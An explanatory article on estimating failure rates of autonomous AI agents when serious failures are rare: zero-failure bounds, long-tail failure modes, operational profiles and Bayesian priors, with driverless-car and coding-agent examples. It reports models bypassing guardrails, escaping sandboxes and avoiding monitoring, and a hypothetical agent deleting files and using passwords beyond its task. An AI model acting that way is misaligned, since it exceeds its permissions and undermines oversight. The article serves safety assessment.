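# Estimating the failure rates of autonomous AI agents when failures are rare and of many kinds

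## What a failure rate is and what a long tail of failures means

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands, edit files, send messages and spend money, often for long stretches without a person watching. People who deploy an agent want to know how often it will do harm. When failures are common, a few hundred trials give a usable estimate. But a good agent's serious failures are rare and of many kinds, so a test of practical size may show a given kind once or never. Engineers faced a similar problem with safety software for industrial plants and later with self-driving cars, and most of the statistical methods that people now apply to agents come from that work.

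In an invented example, a company plans to give a coding agent 10 million runs a year, where a run is one complete task from instruction to finish. It has tested the agent on 1 million runs, and in 60 of them the agent did something nobody had authorised, such as deleting files outside its task or using a password it found in a configuration file. Reviewers sorted these 60 failures into 40 kinds. No run ended in an irreversible loss, such as the destruction of the only copy of a customer's data. The company wants to know what to expect in the coming year, but it can't determine this from the raw counts alone.

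### Failures, faults and failure modes

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines terms for describing failures in computing systems in general. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. A fault is the established or supposed cause of a bad internal state that can lead to a failure. A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it, and many bad internal states never cause a failure. Failure modes are the different forms a failure can take.

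A failure is a run in which the agent does something the assessor defined in advance as harmful. The underlying fault may be in the model, such as a learned habit of removing whatever blocks the task, or in the agent's environment, such as a server that leaves passwords readable. Faults in the model and the environment often combine, and one fault can produce failures that look quite different.

A failure mode is a class of failures that the assessor chooses to treat as the same kind. Reviewers who group every misuse of a password together might reduce the 40 kinds to 12, while stricter reviewers who separate cases by tool and file type might count 55. The total number of failures is 60 either way. It seems sensible to group failures that a single repair would fix, but often nobody knows which those are until after the repair.

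The number of faults or failure modes in a system is a poor guide to how often it fails. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, describes a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

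### What a rate has to specify

A failure rate is the probability that a run drawn from a stated mix of work is a failure. In symbols,

failure rate = Σ p(x) · f(x),

where p(x) is the probability that the agent meets task x in use, f(x) is the probability that it fails on that task, and the sum runs over all tasks. Zhao gives the version for a deterministic program, in which f(x) is either 0 or 1. A language model samples its output at random, so f(x) can lie anywhere between.

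The distribution p is the operational profile. Changing it changes the failure rate even if the agent stays the same. Zhao cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. A user whose work is 90% the easier material and 10% the harder would see about 87% correct answers, and one with the reverse mix would see about 59%.

A rate also needs a unit. The coding agent failed in 60 of a million runs. Suppose a run takes half an hour and contains 50 actions on average, and each failed run contains one unauthorised action. Then the agent takes 1.2 unauthorised actions per million actions, or one in about 8,300 hours of operation. If neither the agent nor its work changed, it would fail 600 times in a year of 10 million runs. These figures all describe the same behaviour, but a board would probably react differently to "about one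 in a million actions" than to "600 a year".

The definition of harm can matter more than either. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, give figures for American roads in 2013: nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, 2.3 million injuries and 32,719 deaths. That is 77 injuries but only about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, so two reasonable measures of how dangerous driving is differ by a factor of seventy. The gap is even wider for the coding agent, which took 60 unauthorised actions but caused no irreversible losses. Its rate of irreversible loss could still be above zero. If one run in 2 million destroyed something irreplaceable, the company should expect five such losses a year, yet a test of a million runs would show none about 61% of the time.

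A failure count should also include runs that could have ended badly but didn't. Writing about self-driving cars in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman argues that a potentially severe event remains a safety issue even when no harm follows, because "getting lucky doesn't scale". Because failures differ in their consequences, Avižienis and colleagues sort failure modes into ranked severity levels, each usually with its own maximum acceptable probability. Zhao notes that the probability of failure, the rate of some event and the expected severity are different quantities, so an assessor has to pick one before testing starts.

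Zhao illustrates a complete claim with a hypothetical threshold for a customer-support model. The operator accepts the model only if the 95% upper confidence bound on its probability of a failure of severity 3 or worse is below 2.5%. That probability is for one billing-dispute conversation with a customer from a stated population. The procedure used to compute the bound gives a value below the true rate at most 5% of the time. The claim leaves little doubt about what it covers, but the grader, the person or model that decides whether each run was a failure, may still be wrong.

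Published incident counts seldom come with this much information. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, a September 2026 article for the news outlet Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which the companies' models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The models had bypassed guardrails, escaped from sandboxes (closed test environments) and tried to avoid monitoring, among other things. The count is high partly because the companies run so many tests. According to Mills's sources, they carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, and at that volume even a small percentage of problematic runs produces a very large number of incidents.

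The report does not give the number of runs that produced the incidents, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate from it. The rate would be 3% if 30,000 incidents came from a million runs, but 0.003% if they came from a billion. The incidents include successful and unsuccessful attempts, from both real use and internal testing. Some of the testing resembled red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke misbehaviour. Most of the incidents have caused no known harm in the real world. The one percentage Mills gives comes from adversarial experiments, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 sought to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of test runs. The model could not solve the tasks in those experiments from inside the sandbox. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. The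 six reports do not necessarily contradict Mills's tens of thousands of incidents, because one report can cover many runs and Mills's figure covers two companies.

### Three things that people call a long tail

According to *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), people in the field often discussed the "long-tail challenge" although nobody had defined it. The phrase still has at least three meanings, which call for different remedies.

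Koopman uses "long tail" for huge numbers of situations that are each unlikely but together carry too much risk to ignore. Many are unusual combinations of familiar things. For example, a self-driving car may reliably recognize pedestrians, poles and stop signs but still misread a construction worker who holds a stop sign on a pole. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an essay by John Wentworth, estimates that if any six of 100 subsystems can interact to cause a new problem, there are 100⁶, or a trillion, places for problems to arise. (Counting each set of six only once gives about 1.2 billion, which is still far too many to repair one at a time.) A commenter on the essay replied that a large number of possible failures does not make failures likely. That is correct, so a long tail in this sense must have many rare failure modes that together account for a substantial share of the total failure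 rate.

Other writers use "long tail" to mean rare events with enormous consequences. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) gives the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 as examples. If the probability density of a loss of size x is proportional to x^(−a), the probabilities add up to one as long as a exceeds 1, but the expected loss is finite only if a exceeds 2. When a is between 1 and 2, every single loss is finite but the expected loss is infinite. Wentworth imagines a fire insurer whose claims follow such a distribution. The insurer eliminates 95% of fires by preventing each kind after it occurs, but its expected loss is still infinite.

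Commenters objected that an insurer cannot owe more than the sum of its policies. Such a ceiling makes the average loss finite, but the average can still be hard to estimate. With a = 1.5 and losses between 1 and 10,000, for example, the average loss is 100, and about 69% of it comes from the 2% of losses above 1,000. In the discussion, Wentworth conceded the main point, that most long-tail problems other than threats to human survival come from many unrelated events with bounded consequences.

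Risk can also concentrate in a few prompts. The elicitation probability of a prompt is the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour when someone samples the model once. If a million equally common prompts each have an elicitation probability of one in a million, the average is one in a million. The average is the same if ten of the prompts have a probability of one in ten and the rest have zero, but then a user who sends one of those ten prompts 20 times has an 88% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) examines a similar issue, how forecasts of rare failures depend on the shape of the upper end of a model's risk scores.

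The statistical methods divide roughly along these lines. Where there are many rare modes, assessors can estimate the missing mass, which is the total probability of modes that testing has not yet shown, and can use reliability growth models, which describe how the failure rate falls as people find and fix failures. Severe outcomes are usually too rare to observe directly, so assessors can use importance sampling, which samples from a distribution in which failures are common and then reweights the results, or staged estimation, which multiplies the probability of reaching an intermediate step by the probability of going from there to the disaster. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, suits risk concentrated in a few prompts because it extrapolates from the highest elicitation probabilities in a test to the higher ones that would appear in wider use. Failure-free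 testing, the simplest method, uses a run of tests without failures to put an upper bound on the total failure rate, however many modes there are. But actuaries also apply extreme value theory to large losses, for example, and importance sampling works poorly when there are many modes that nobody has thought of.

### Two agents that fail equally often

The effect of the number of failure modes is easiest to see when the total failure rate is held fixed. Suppose two agents each fail once in 10,000 runs on average, but one has a single failure mode and the other has 10,000, each with a probability of 1 in 100 million per run. Engineers test each agent for 1 million runs, then repair every mode they have seen, perfectly and without side effects.

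| | One mode | 10,000 modes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures in the test | 100 | 100 |
| Expected number of different modes seen | 1 | about 99.5 |
| Modes still unseen | 0 | about 9,900 |
| Expected failures in the next 10 million runs without repairs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected failures in the next 10 million runs after repairs | 0 | about 990 |

A hundred failures in a million runs give the same estimate of the total failure rate, with the same margin of error, whether the failures are all alike or all different. Repairing the failures found in the test eliminates the single-mode agent's failures but reduces the other agent's failure rate by only 1%. If the engineers kept repairing each new mode when it first appeared, they would need about 69 million runs to halve that agent's failure rate.

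The contrast follows a model of self-driving car testing in Koopman's *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018). Koopman assumed one unsafe "surprise" per million miles and a billion miles of testing. With 100 kinds of surprise, each turns up about ten times and, with luck, engineers fix them all. With 100,000 kinds, testing reveals only 1% of them, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes in its abstract that a heavy tail of surprises could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving and fixing failures as they occur.

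The argument depends on two assumptions that may not hold for a real system. The first is that all the modes are equally rare. Adams's faults varied widely in how often they occurred, and when some modes are much more common than others, the early repairs remove the common ones and lower the failure rate a good deal. The second is that each repair fixes exactly one mode. Retraining a model might fix hundreds of related modes at once, which would make the tail much less of an obstacle. It might also fix none. Koopman cites a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's driverless cars to stop for school buses. In the discussion of Wentworth's essay, one commenter pointed out that the big technology companies build extremely complex software by fixing bugs as they come up. Wentworth agreed, but replied that the software is still full of bugs, which its makers can tolerate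 because the bugs rarely kill anyone. So part of the disagreement is about how low the failure rate has to be, which depends on what the system is used for.

A change of use also affects the two agents differently. Suppose the single mode occurs only in database migrations, which make up 1% of the work in the test. That agent then fails in one migration out of 100. A customer who spends half of all runs on migrations will see a failure in one run out of 200, fifty times the measured rate, and a customer who never migrates a database will see none. With 10,000 modes spread over all kinds of work, a new customer's work makes some modes more likely and others less likely, and the changes largely cancel. If each mode's probability were multiplied by an independent random factor with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the total failure rate would typically change by only about 1%. The changes no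 longer cancel if many modes become more likely together, as might happen when a customer connects the agent to unfamiliar tools. New work can also bring new modes.

The company's coding agent falls between these extremes. The reviewers found 40 kinds of failure among its 60 failures, whereas a single mode would have produced one kind and 10,000 equally rare modes would almost certainly have produced 59 or 60. Some kinds therefore recurred, and repairing those should lower the failure rate by more than the 1% reduction for the many-mode agent. But at least 20 of the 40 kinds appeared only once, so there are probably others that have not appeared yet.

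## What failure-free testing can show

The company cannot count the kinds of failure that its test missed, but it can still put an upper bound on how often the agent fails. Its only evidence about irreversible losses is that none occurred in a million runs. Reliability engineers have a standard calculation for bounding the rate of such losses from this evidence.

### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the probability that a run ends in an irreversible loss. Assume for now that p stays the same throughout the test and that one run has no influence on another. A single run is clean with probability 1 − p, so n runs in a row are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the more surprising a clean test becomes. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of p at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

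(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is −ln(0.05), or 2.996, rounded up, and the approximation is within 2% of the exact bound once n reaches 100. After a million runs with no irreversible loss, the bound is 3 in a million. The company plans 10 million runs a year, so it should be prepared for up to 30 such losses a year.

Kalra and Paddock solve the same equation for n to find how many clean trials are needed to support a given claim. To show at 95% confidence that it should expect no more than one irreversible loss a year, the company has to bound the rate at 1 in 10 million. This takes 30 million clean runs, or three years of the agent's planned work. The same ratio applies to any system. Showing that it should expect no more than one failure in some period takes a clean test three times as long as that period. According to Kalra and Paddock, the car industry sometimes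 uses 50% confidence for vehicle components. At that level the company would need about 7 million clean runs, compared with 46 million at 99%.

An agent also has to be much better than the target to have a reasonable chance of passing. If its true failure rate is exactly 1 in 10 million, it will complete 30 million runs without a loss only 5% of the time. If the rate is 1 in 20 million, it will pass 22% of the time, and if the rate is 1 in 100 million, it will pass 74% of the time.

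The method still works if the test produces a few failures. The assessor finds the failure rate at which that many failures or fewer would occur only 5% of the time. For a test of a million runs, the results are as follows:

| Failures in the test | Upper bound per million runs (95%) | Expected failures a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 30 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 47 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 78 |
| 60 | 74 | 740 |

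The bottom row is the company's count of unauthorised actions. Its best estimate was 600 a year, and the upper bound is only about a quarter higher. For irreversible loss, where the company observed no failures, it has an upper bound but no useful estimate, because the true rate could be 3 in a million or 3 in a trillion.

The 95% confidence level applies across all tests, including those that find failures, so it does not hold for a group selected because their tests were clean. Suppose 1,000 companies each test an agent with a true rate of 4 losses per million runs. About 18 of them will complete a million runs without a loss and report an upper bound of 3 per million, which is below the true rate. This is consistent with 95% confidence, because fewer than 5% of the companies that ran the test reported a false bound. But a regulator who hears only from those 18 will receive a false bound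 every time. One company can create the same problem by testing candidate models until one passes. If ten candidates each have a true rate of 3 losses per million runs, there is a 40% chance that at least one will complete a million runs without a loss.

The formula holds even when a few tasks carry nearly all the risk, as long as the testers draw tasks at random from the stated mix of work. It also requires that the test runs resemble the agent's real work, that losses do not arrive in clusters, that reviewers would have noticed any loss, and that the agent in use is the one the company tested.

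### Why the number of failure modes drops out

The derivation doesn't depend on how a loss comes about. A run is clean only if none of the agent's failure modes occurs, so a clean test is evidence about their total probability, whether the agent has one way of destroying data or 10,000. An agent with a single failure mode at 3 in a million per run has a 5% chance of getting through a million runs without a loss, and so does an agent with 10,000 modes at 3 in 10 billion each.

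Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that faults in a program can interact, and one can hide another, which complicates most attempts to model a long series of failures. An assessor who cares only about the time to the first failure can ignore these complications.

So having many rare failure modes does not weaken this bound. The bound covers even modes that nobody has imagined, provided that reviewers would recognise the resulting loss. This is a considerable advantage when testing a general-purpose agent, because any list of its possible failures is probably incomplete.

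The advantage disappears if the assessor bounds each mode separately. Suppose a safety team lists 40 ways the coding agent might cause an irreversible loss. None of them occurred in a million runs, so the team bounds each one at 3 in a million. The 40 bounds add up to 120 in a million, or 1,200 losses a year, which is 40 times the bound the team would get by treating all the modes as one total. If the team wants 95% confidence that all 40 bounds hold together, each has to rise to about 6.7 in a million, and the sum rises to 267 in a million.

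The sum is so loose because it allows every mode to have its worst rate at the same time. If all 40 modes had rates of 3 in a million, the team would have expected about 120 losses in its test, and the chance of seeing none would have been about 1 in 10^52. The test effectively rules this out, but the team ignored this evidence by looking at one mode at a time.

The same thing happens with the 60 unauthorised actions. Using their total count gives an upper bound of 74 in a million on the failure rate. Calculating a separate bound for each of the 40 kinds and adding them gives between 215 and 221 in a million, depending on how the 60 failures divide among the kinds. This sum still leaves out any kind that did not appear in the test.

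Within one level of severity, the total failure rate is the quantity to bound. Teams still have good reasons to study failure modes separately, because they can't tell from the total alone what to repair or how the rate would change for a customer with different work.

### The problem of very high reliability

The factor of three matters little when the target is modest, but it becomes a serious obstacle when lives depend on the system. Two pairs of researchers calculated the size of that obstacle in the early 1990s. Littlewood and Strigini started from a common requirement that civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. They note that even this rate corresponds to about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. By the zero-failure formula, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the requirement takes 3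 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a whole 10-hour mission. They calculated that engineers testing one copy of a system that just meets this target should expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait is still 114 years.

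Redundancy could let engineers establish a very low failure rate without a very long test, if the redundant parts fail independently. Three teams could write the same program separately, and the system could use the majority output, so that it fails only when at least two versions are wrong on the same input. In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails once in a million executions, which is often enough to measure. If the versions fail independently, two or more fail together about 3 times in a trillion executions, and a system running once a second has about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in an hour.

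The versions may not fail independently. Butler and Finelli show that the hourly failure probability could be as high as about 1% if the versions tend to fail on the same inputs. To show by experiment that joint failures are rare enough, engineers would have to measure their rate directly, which is the test they were trying to avoid. We should expect some dependence because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, some inputs are harder than others, so one version's failure on an input suggests that the others may fail on it too. In the experiments they cite, separately written versions improved reliability, but by much less than independence would imply. The same doubt applies to using a second language model to check the first, particularly if the two were trained on similar data.

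Littlewood and Strigini also asked what someone should believe after a long clean test. They used Bayesian inference, in which the assessor starts with a probability distribution over possible failure rates (the prior) and updates it on the test results. One simple prior is uniform, treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean runs, the probability that the next m runs are also clean is then

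(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

When m equals n, this probability is almost exactly one half. Littlewood and Strigini get the same answer for a system that runs continuously, though they represent ignorance slightly differently. After a million clean runs, the company therefore has an even chance of getting through the next million without an irreversible loss, and only about a 9% chance of getting through the full year of 10 million.

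The 9% is somewhat suspect because it depends on a uniform prior, which gives only a one-in-a-million chance, before any testing, that the agent's loss rate is below one in a million. Few people who had worked with the agent would start out so pessimistic. Littlewood and Strigini accept that one can quibble about how to represent ignorance, but they argue that no other way of representing it would close a gap of several orders of magnitude. In one of their examples, an engineer wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours after testing for only a thousand. To reach that conclusion, the engineer essentially has to believe it before the test begins.

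The limit on what testing can establish depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for testing, and it moves as technology changes. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on this work after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and rejected the common reading that it set a fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands. They wrote that because fast, cheap computers had already made very long simulated tests possible, other doubts had become more important, such as whether engineers could trust the simulated environment and the procedure for deciding if an answer was right.

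That description fits AI agents well. Thirty million half-hour runs come to 15 million hours, which 10,000 copies of the coding agent could complete in about nine weeks. No manufacturer could test aircraft on that scale. The company would need to find 30 million realistic tasks, pay for the computing, and check each run for losses, which is all hard but would not take centuries. Its target is also less extreme. One loss in 10 million half-hour runs is one in 5 million hours, just outside the range that Butler and Finelli call ultrareliable, which starts at one in 10 million hours. But a company that ran a billion agent runs a year and wanted no more than one catastrophe in a decade would need 30 billion clean runs, and the old argument would apply to it almost fully.

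### Waymo's injuries and deaths

The driving record of Waymo, a driverless-car company, is an example of data that can establish much about common failures but little about rare ones. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, after adjusting for where in each city its cars drive.

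Waymo's cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. Over the whole distance, that comes to about 182 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,023. Chance might move a count of 182 up or down by about 15%, which is much smaller than the 82% difference, so far less driving would have been enough to detect it. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered only about 50 million of Waymo's miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

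Crashes that cause serious injury or death are rarer, but Waymo's rate is still clearly lower than that of human drivers. Its figures imply about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The upper bound for a count of 3 is 7.8, and even at that bound Waymo's rate would be less than a sixth of the human one.

Waymo's record provides little evidence about deaths alone. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate since 2014 at roughly 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would cause three or four deaths over Waymo's total distance. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that it was no more deadly than the human average of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Waymo has driven almost exactly that far, so its record would only just support that claim if none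 of its crashes had been fatal. A single fatal crash would raise the upper bound on its death rate to about 1.7 per 100 million miles, well above the human average.

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result. (The comparison with the national average is also rough, because that average includes freeways and counts people killed, while Waymo's comparison covers surface streets and counts vehicles in crashes.) Waymo's cars may well prevent deaths about as effectively as they prevent injuries. But to show that they cause 82% fewer deaths than human drivers from death-free driving alone, Waymo would need about 1.5 billion miles without a death. Measuring the death rate, rather than only setting an upper limit on it, takes even more miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet as deadly as human drivers would need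 8.8 billion miles, since an estimate accurate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths.

Combining data from different software versions creates another difficulty, which matters even more for AI agents. Waymo's total includes miles from many versions. Waymo argues that splitting the data would weaken the statistics, and adds that recent miles make up a larger share of the total. The combined total is a reasonable basis for judging how the service has affected road safety so far, but it is weaker evidence about the latest version, which may have faults that the earlier ones lacked. If the company with the coding agent replaced its model every three months, each version would do about 2.5 million runs. Even with no losses in those runs, no version could support a bound tighter than 1.2 losses per million runs.

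### Adding a limited amount of prior confidence

In practice, developers know something about a system's safety before they test it. One of the researchers who revisited Kalra and Paddock's problem argued, in a post quoted in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that no company would develop a car without taking precautions that justify some confidence before the car reaches the road. The useful question is how much the driving adds to that confidence.

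Ordinary Bayesian inference can estimate a failure rate even when testing finds no failures, but it needs a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Assessors seldom know enough to specify one, so they tend to pick a mathematically convenient curve. Many observed failures would outweigh that choice, but when there are few or none, it can determine the result.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses a more cautious method, conservative Bayesian inference, which engineers had earlier applied to systems such as nuclear plant protection. The assessor states only one belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100 million". Infinitely many priors fit that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim.

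To see what the worst prior looks like, suppose the company wants to claim that its rate of irreversible loss is at most 1 in a million, and imagine an opponent who wants the claim to fail. The opponent has to respect the stated belief but can otherwise place the probability anywhere. The 90% has to go on rates of 1 in 100 million or less. A clean test favours low rates, so the opponent places all of it at the top of that range. The remaining 10% goes just above 1 in a million. There the claim is false, but a clean test is still as likely as it can be for a false claim. If θ is the prior confidence, ε the rate it refers to and p the rate in the claim, then after n clean runs

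confidence = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

Suppose the prior probability is 90% that an agent's true failure rate is 1 in 100 million and 10% that it is 1 in a million. A million runs without a failure have a probability of 99.0% at the lower rate and 36.8% at the higher one. After a million such runs, the probability that the lower rate is the true one is 0.891 / (0.891 + 0.037), or 96%.

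This is the general formula that Zhao and colleagues prove, with the number of failures set to zero, and it reproduces their published figures. They calculate how many miles a car must drive without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that it is as safe as a human driver. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver needs 69 million miles, while one who is only 10% confident needs 476 million. The figure in Kalra and Paddock's analysis is 275 million.

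For the coding agent, the same two levels of prior confidence would require about 755,000 and 5.2 million clean runs to support a claim of 1 in a million, while the zero-failure bound requires 3 million. The two methods need about the same amount of testing when the prior confidence is close to 50%. An assessor who thinks the agent will probably miss its design target should therefore want more evidence than the zero-failure bound requires.

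The 96% also depends a good deal on the company's prior belief. The company was at least 90% confident before the first run, and the million clean runs cut its remaining doubt from 10% to 4%. The test adds almost nothing for a stricter claim. To expect no more than one loss a year, the company needs a rate of at most 1 in 10 million, and the test raises its confidence in that claim only from 90% to 90.8%. Zhao and colleagues point out that if the claim is stricter than the prior belief, no amount of clean testing will support it, because the opponent can put all the probability above the claimed rate.

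A single failure also sharply lowers the confidence this method gives. Suppose the company had seen one irreversible loss in its million runs. Even if the favourable 90% stayed at exactly 1 in 100 million, the confidence would drop from 96% to about 19%. If the opponent moved the 90% to a far lower rate, at which a loss would be almost impossible, the confidence would fall practically to zero. In Zhao and colleagues' example with 43 deaths, an assessor with 90% prior confidence needs about 79 billion miles to support a claim that needs 5 billion under the classical method. They consider the difference justified in the interest of public safety. It seems right that one loss should badly shake a belief that losses are nearly impossible.

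### What could justify the prior

This result depends on whether the company can justify its 90%. The most natural argument is that the developer's earlier models were safe, so the next one probably will be too. Littlewood and Strigini examined this kind of argument for software in general. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor began with no opinion about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To reach 90%, the company would need eight earlier models that had all met the target, and it would need to know that they had. Bounding each model's loss rate at 1 in 100 million takes 300 million clean runs, so the eight models would need 2.4 billion.

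The track-record argument also depends on the new model resembling the old ones in whatever affects safety. Littlewood and Strigini observed that nobody had a convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. The problem looks at least as bad for trained models, since a developer may change the data, training method and tools from one model to the next.

The 60 unauthorised actions in the company's own test are another reason for doubt. If irreversible losses result from such actions, a loss rate of 1 in 100 million means that only one unauthorised action in 6,000 causes such a loss. That could be true if the agent rarely touches anything irreplaceable, but 60 harmless cases are far too few to show it.

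Zhao and colleagues look for the prior in the untrained parts of the system. Engineers cannot yet prove that a learned driving system is correct, but they can surround it with simpler safety mechanisms, such as one that stops the car, and check those by conventional methods. The company could do something similar by keeping backups in storage where the agent cannot delete them. It is much easier to be confident about a storage system with a few simple rules than about everything a language model might do. This approach is especially useful when there are many rare kinds of failure, because one barrier can block thousands of routes to the same loss.

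Even so, 1 in 100 million is a lot to believe about any barrier. An administrator may set the permissions wrongly, or a customer may keep important data somewhere that isn't backed up. Backups also don't protect against other irreversible losses, such as a leaked password or a payment to the wrong person, so each kind of outcome needs its own barrier. Zhao and colleagues themselves say that justifying priors strong enough for the safety now expected of driverless cars is "an unsolved problem".

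Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on such a low failure rate. They cite British guidelines for nuclear plants that barred assessors from assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good the evidence. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection. A similar rule for AI agents would limit how low a failure rate a developer could claim for the model itself. If the limit were also one in 10,000, about 30,000 test runs without a failure would be enough to support a claim at that limit.

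## Testing on the work the agent will actually be given

The zero-failure bound holds only if the test runs resemble the agent's real work. Customers will choose the agent's tasks in the coming year, and their mix of tasks may differ from the one the company chose for its test. If it does, the test can give the wrong failure rate even if the reviewers judged every run correctly.

### The operational profile

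John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, developed a method of software testing to address this problem. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) describes the operational profile as "a quantitative characterization of how a system will be used". It is a list of the things a system does, with the probability of each. In StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, Musa gives the example of Fone Follower, a disguised version of an AT&T service that forwards phone calls and faxes to wherever the subscriber is. The testers had 500 test cases to divide among its operations. Processing a fax call accounted for 17% of expected use, so they gave it 85 cases.

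*Guidelines for statistical testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997) explains the reason for these proportions. If each task is as likely to come up in the test as in real use, the failure rate in the test estimates the failure rate in use. Such testing also finds faults in proportion to how often they cause failures, whereas experts who try extreme inputs may find many faults that users would rarely trigger.

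Zhao compares the two approaches to driving lessons and a driving test. An instructor makes the learner repeat the hardest manoeuvres, while an examiner looks for something closer to ordinary driving. Much safety testing of language models is like the lesson, because testers collect prompts likely to provoke a failure. A model that fails on 10% of those prompts might fail on one ordinary prompt in a thousand or one in a million.

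### When the mix of work changes

When the assessor groups tasks into kinds of work, the formula for the failure rate becomes

overall rate = Σ (share of the work × failure rate on that kind of work).

Suppose the company sorts its million test runs into three kinds. The last two columns of the table show how many failures each kind contributes per million runs, first with the mix of work in the test and then with ten times as much data administration.

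| Kind of work | Test runs | Failures | Rate per million runs of this kind | Contribution, test mix | Contribution, 1% administration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine edits | 900,000 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 8.9 |
| Infrastructure | 99,000 | 10 | 101 | 10 | 9.9 |
| Data administration | 1,000 | 41 | 41,000 | 41 | 410 |
| All work | 1,000,000 | 60 | | 60 | 429 |

Data administration made up 0.1% of the test but produced two thirds of the failures. If it grows to 1% of the work and the other kinds of work shrink in proportion, the overall rate rises about sevenfold, from 60 to 429 per million, even though the agent has not changed. The company would then see about 4,300 unauthorised actions a year instead of the 600 it expected.

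Every extra tenth of a percentage point of data administration in the workload adds about 41 failures per million runs. Weyns and Runeson (2007), in *Sensitivity of Software System Reliability to Usage Profile Changes*, calculate this kind of sensitivity for systems modeled as Markov chains, which move between states with fixed probabilities. Their method also calculates how uncertain the predicted reliability is, given uncertainty about the usage profile.

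The change of mix also weakens the evidence about irreversible losses. The company saw none in a million runs, but only 1,000 of those runs were data administration, and 1,000 runs without a loss can only bound the loss rate on that work at 3 in 1,000. All the risk could lie in data administration, so if it becomes 1% of the work, the upper bound for all work rises from 3 to 30 in a million, or 300 losses a year. Another 9,000 data administration runs without a loss would bring the bound back to 3 in a million and add less than 1% to the size of the test.

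*Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) describes a similar effect in conventional software. In one example, a program runs ten lines of code and then takes one of two ten-line branches. Testers send 99% of executions down one branch and 1% down the other, but real use splits evenly. The rarely tested branch therefore runs 50 times as often in real use as in testing. If a fault is equally likely to be in any line, the bound on the program's failure rate becomes about 17 times higher. If the testers had split their executions evenly, the bound would have been the same whether real use was split evenly or 99 to 1.

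Bishop calls such a test profile "fair", and shows that loops, shared subroutines and linked decisions usually prevent testers from making a profile exactly fair. This would be even harder for an agent, because nobody knows how many potential faults each kind of work could trigger. But the general lesson still applies to agents. An assessor who doubts the forecast of future use should test the rare kinds of work more heavily than their expected share, and use the formula above to calculate the rate for any mix.

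### Replaying real conversations

Developers often have records of past work, which they can use to forecast how a new model will behave. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method for doing this, called Deployment Simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes it in full. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations and keep each conversation up to that point, which they call the prefix. They discard the old model's reply and have the unreleased model write a new one. A language model grader then checks the new reply for each behaviour on a list. The share of replies that show a behaviour is the forecast of its rate after release. After release, the researchers run the same grader on the model's real conversations to see how accurate the forecast was.

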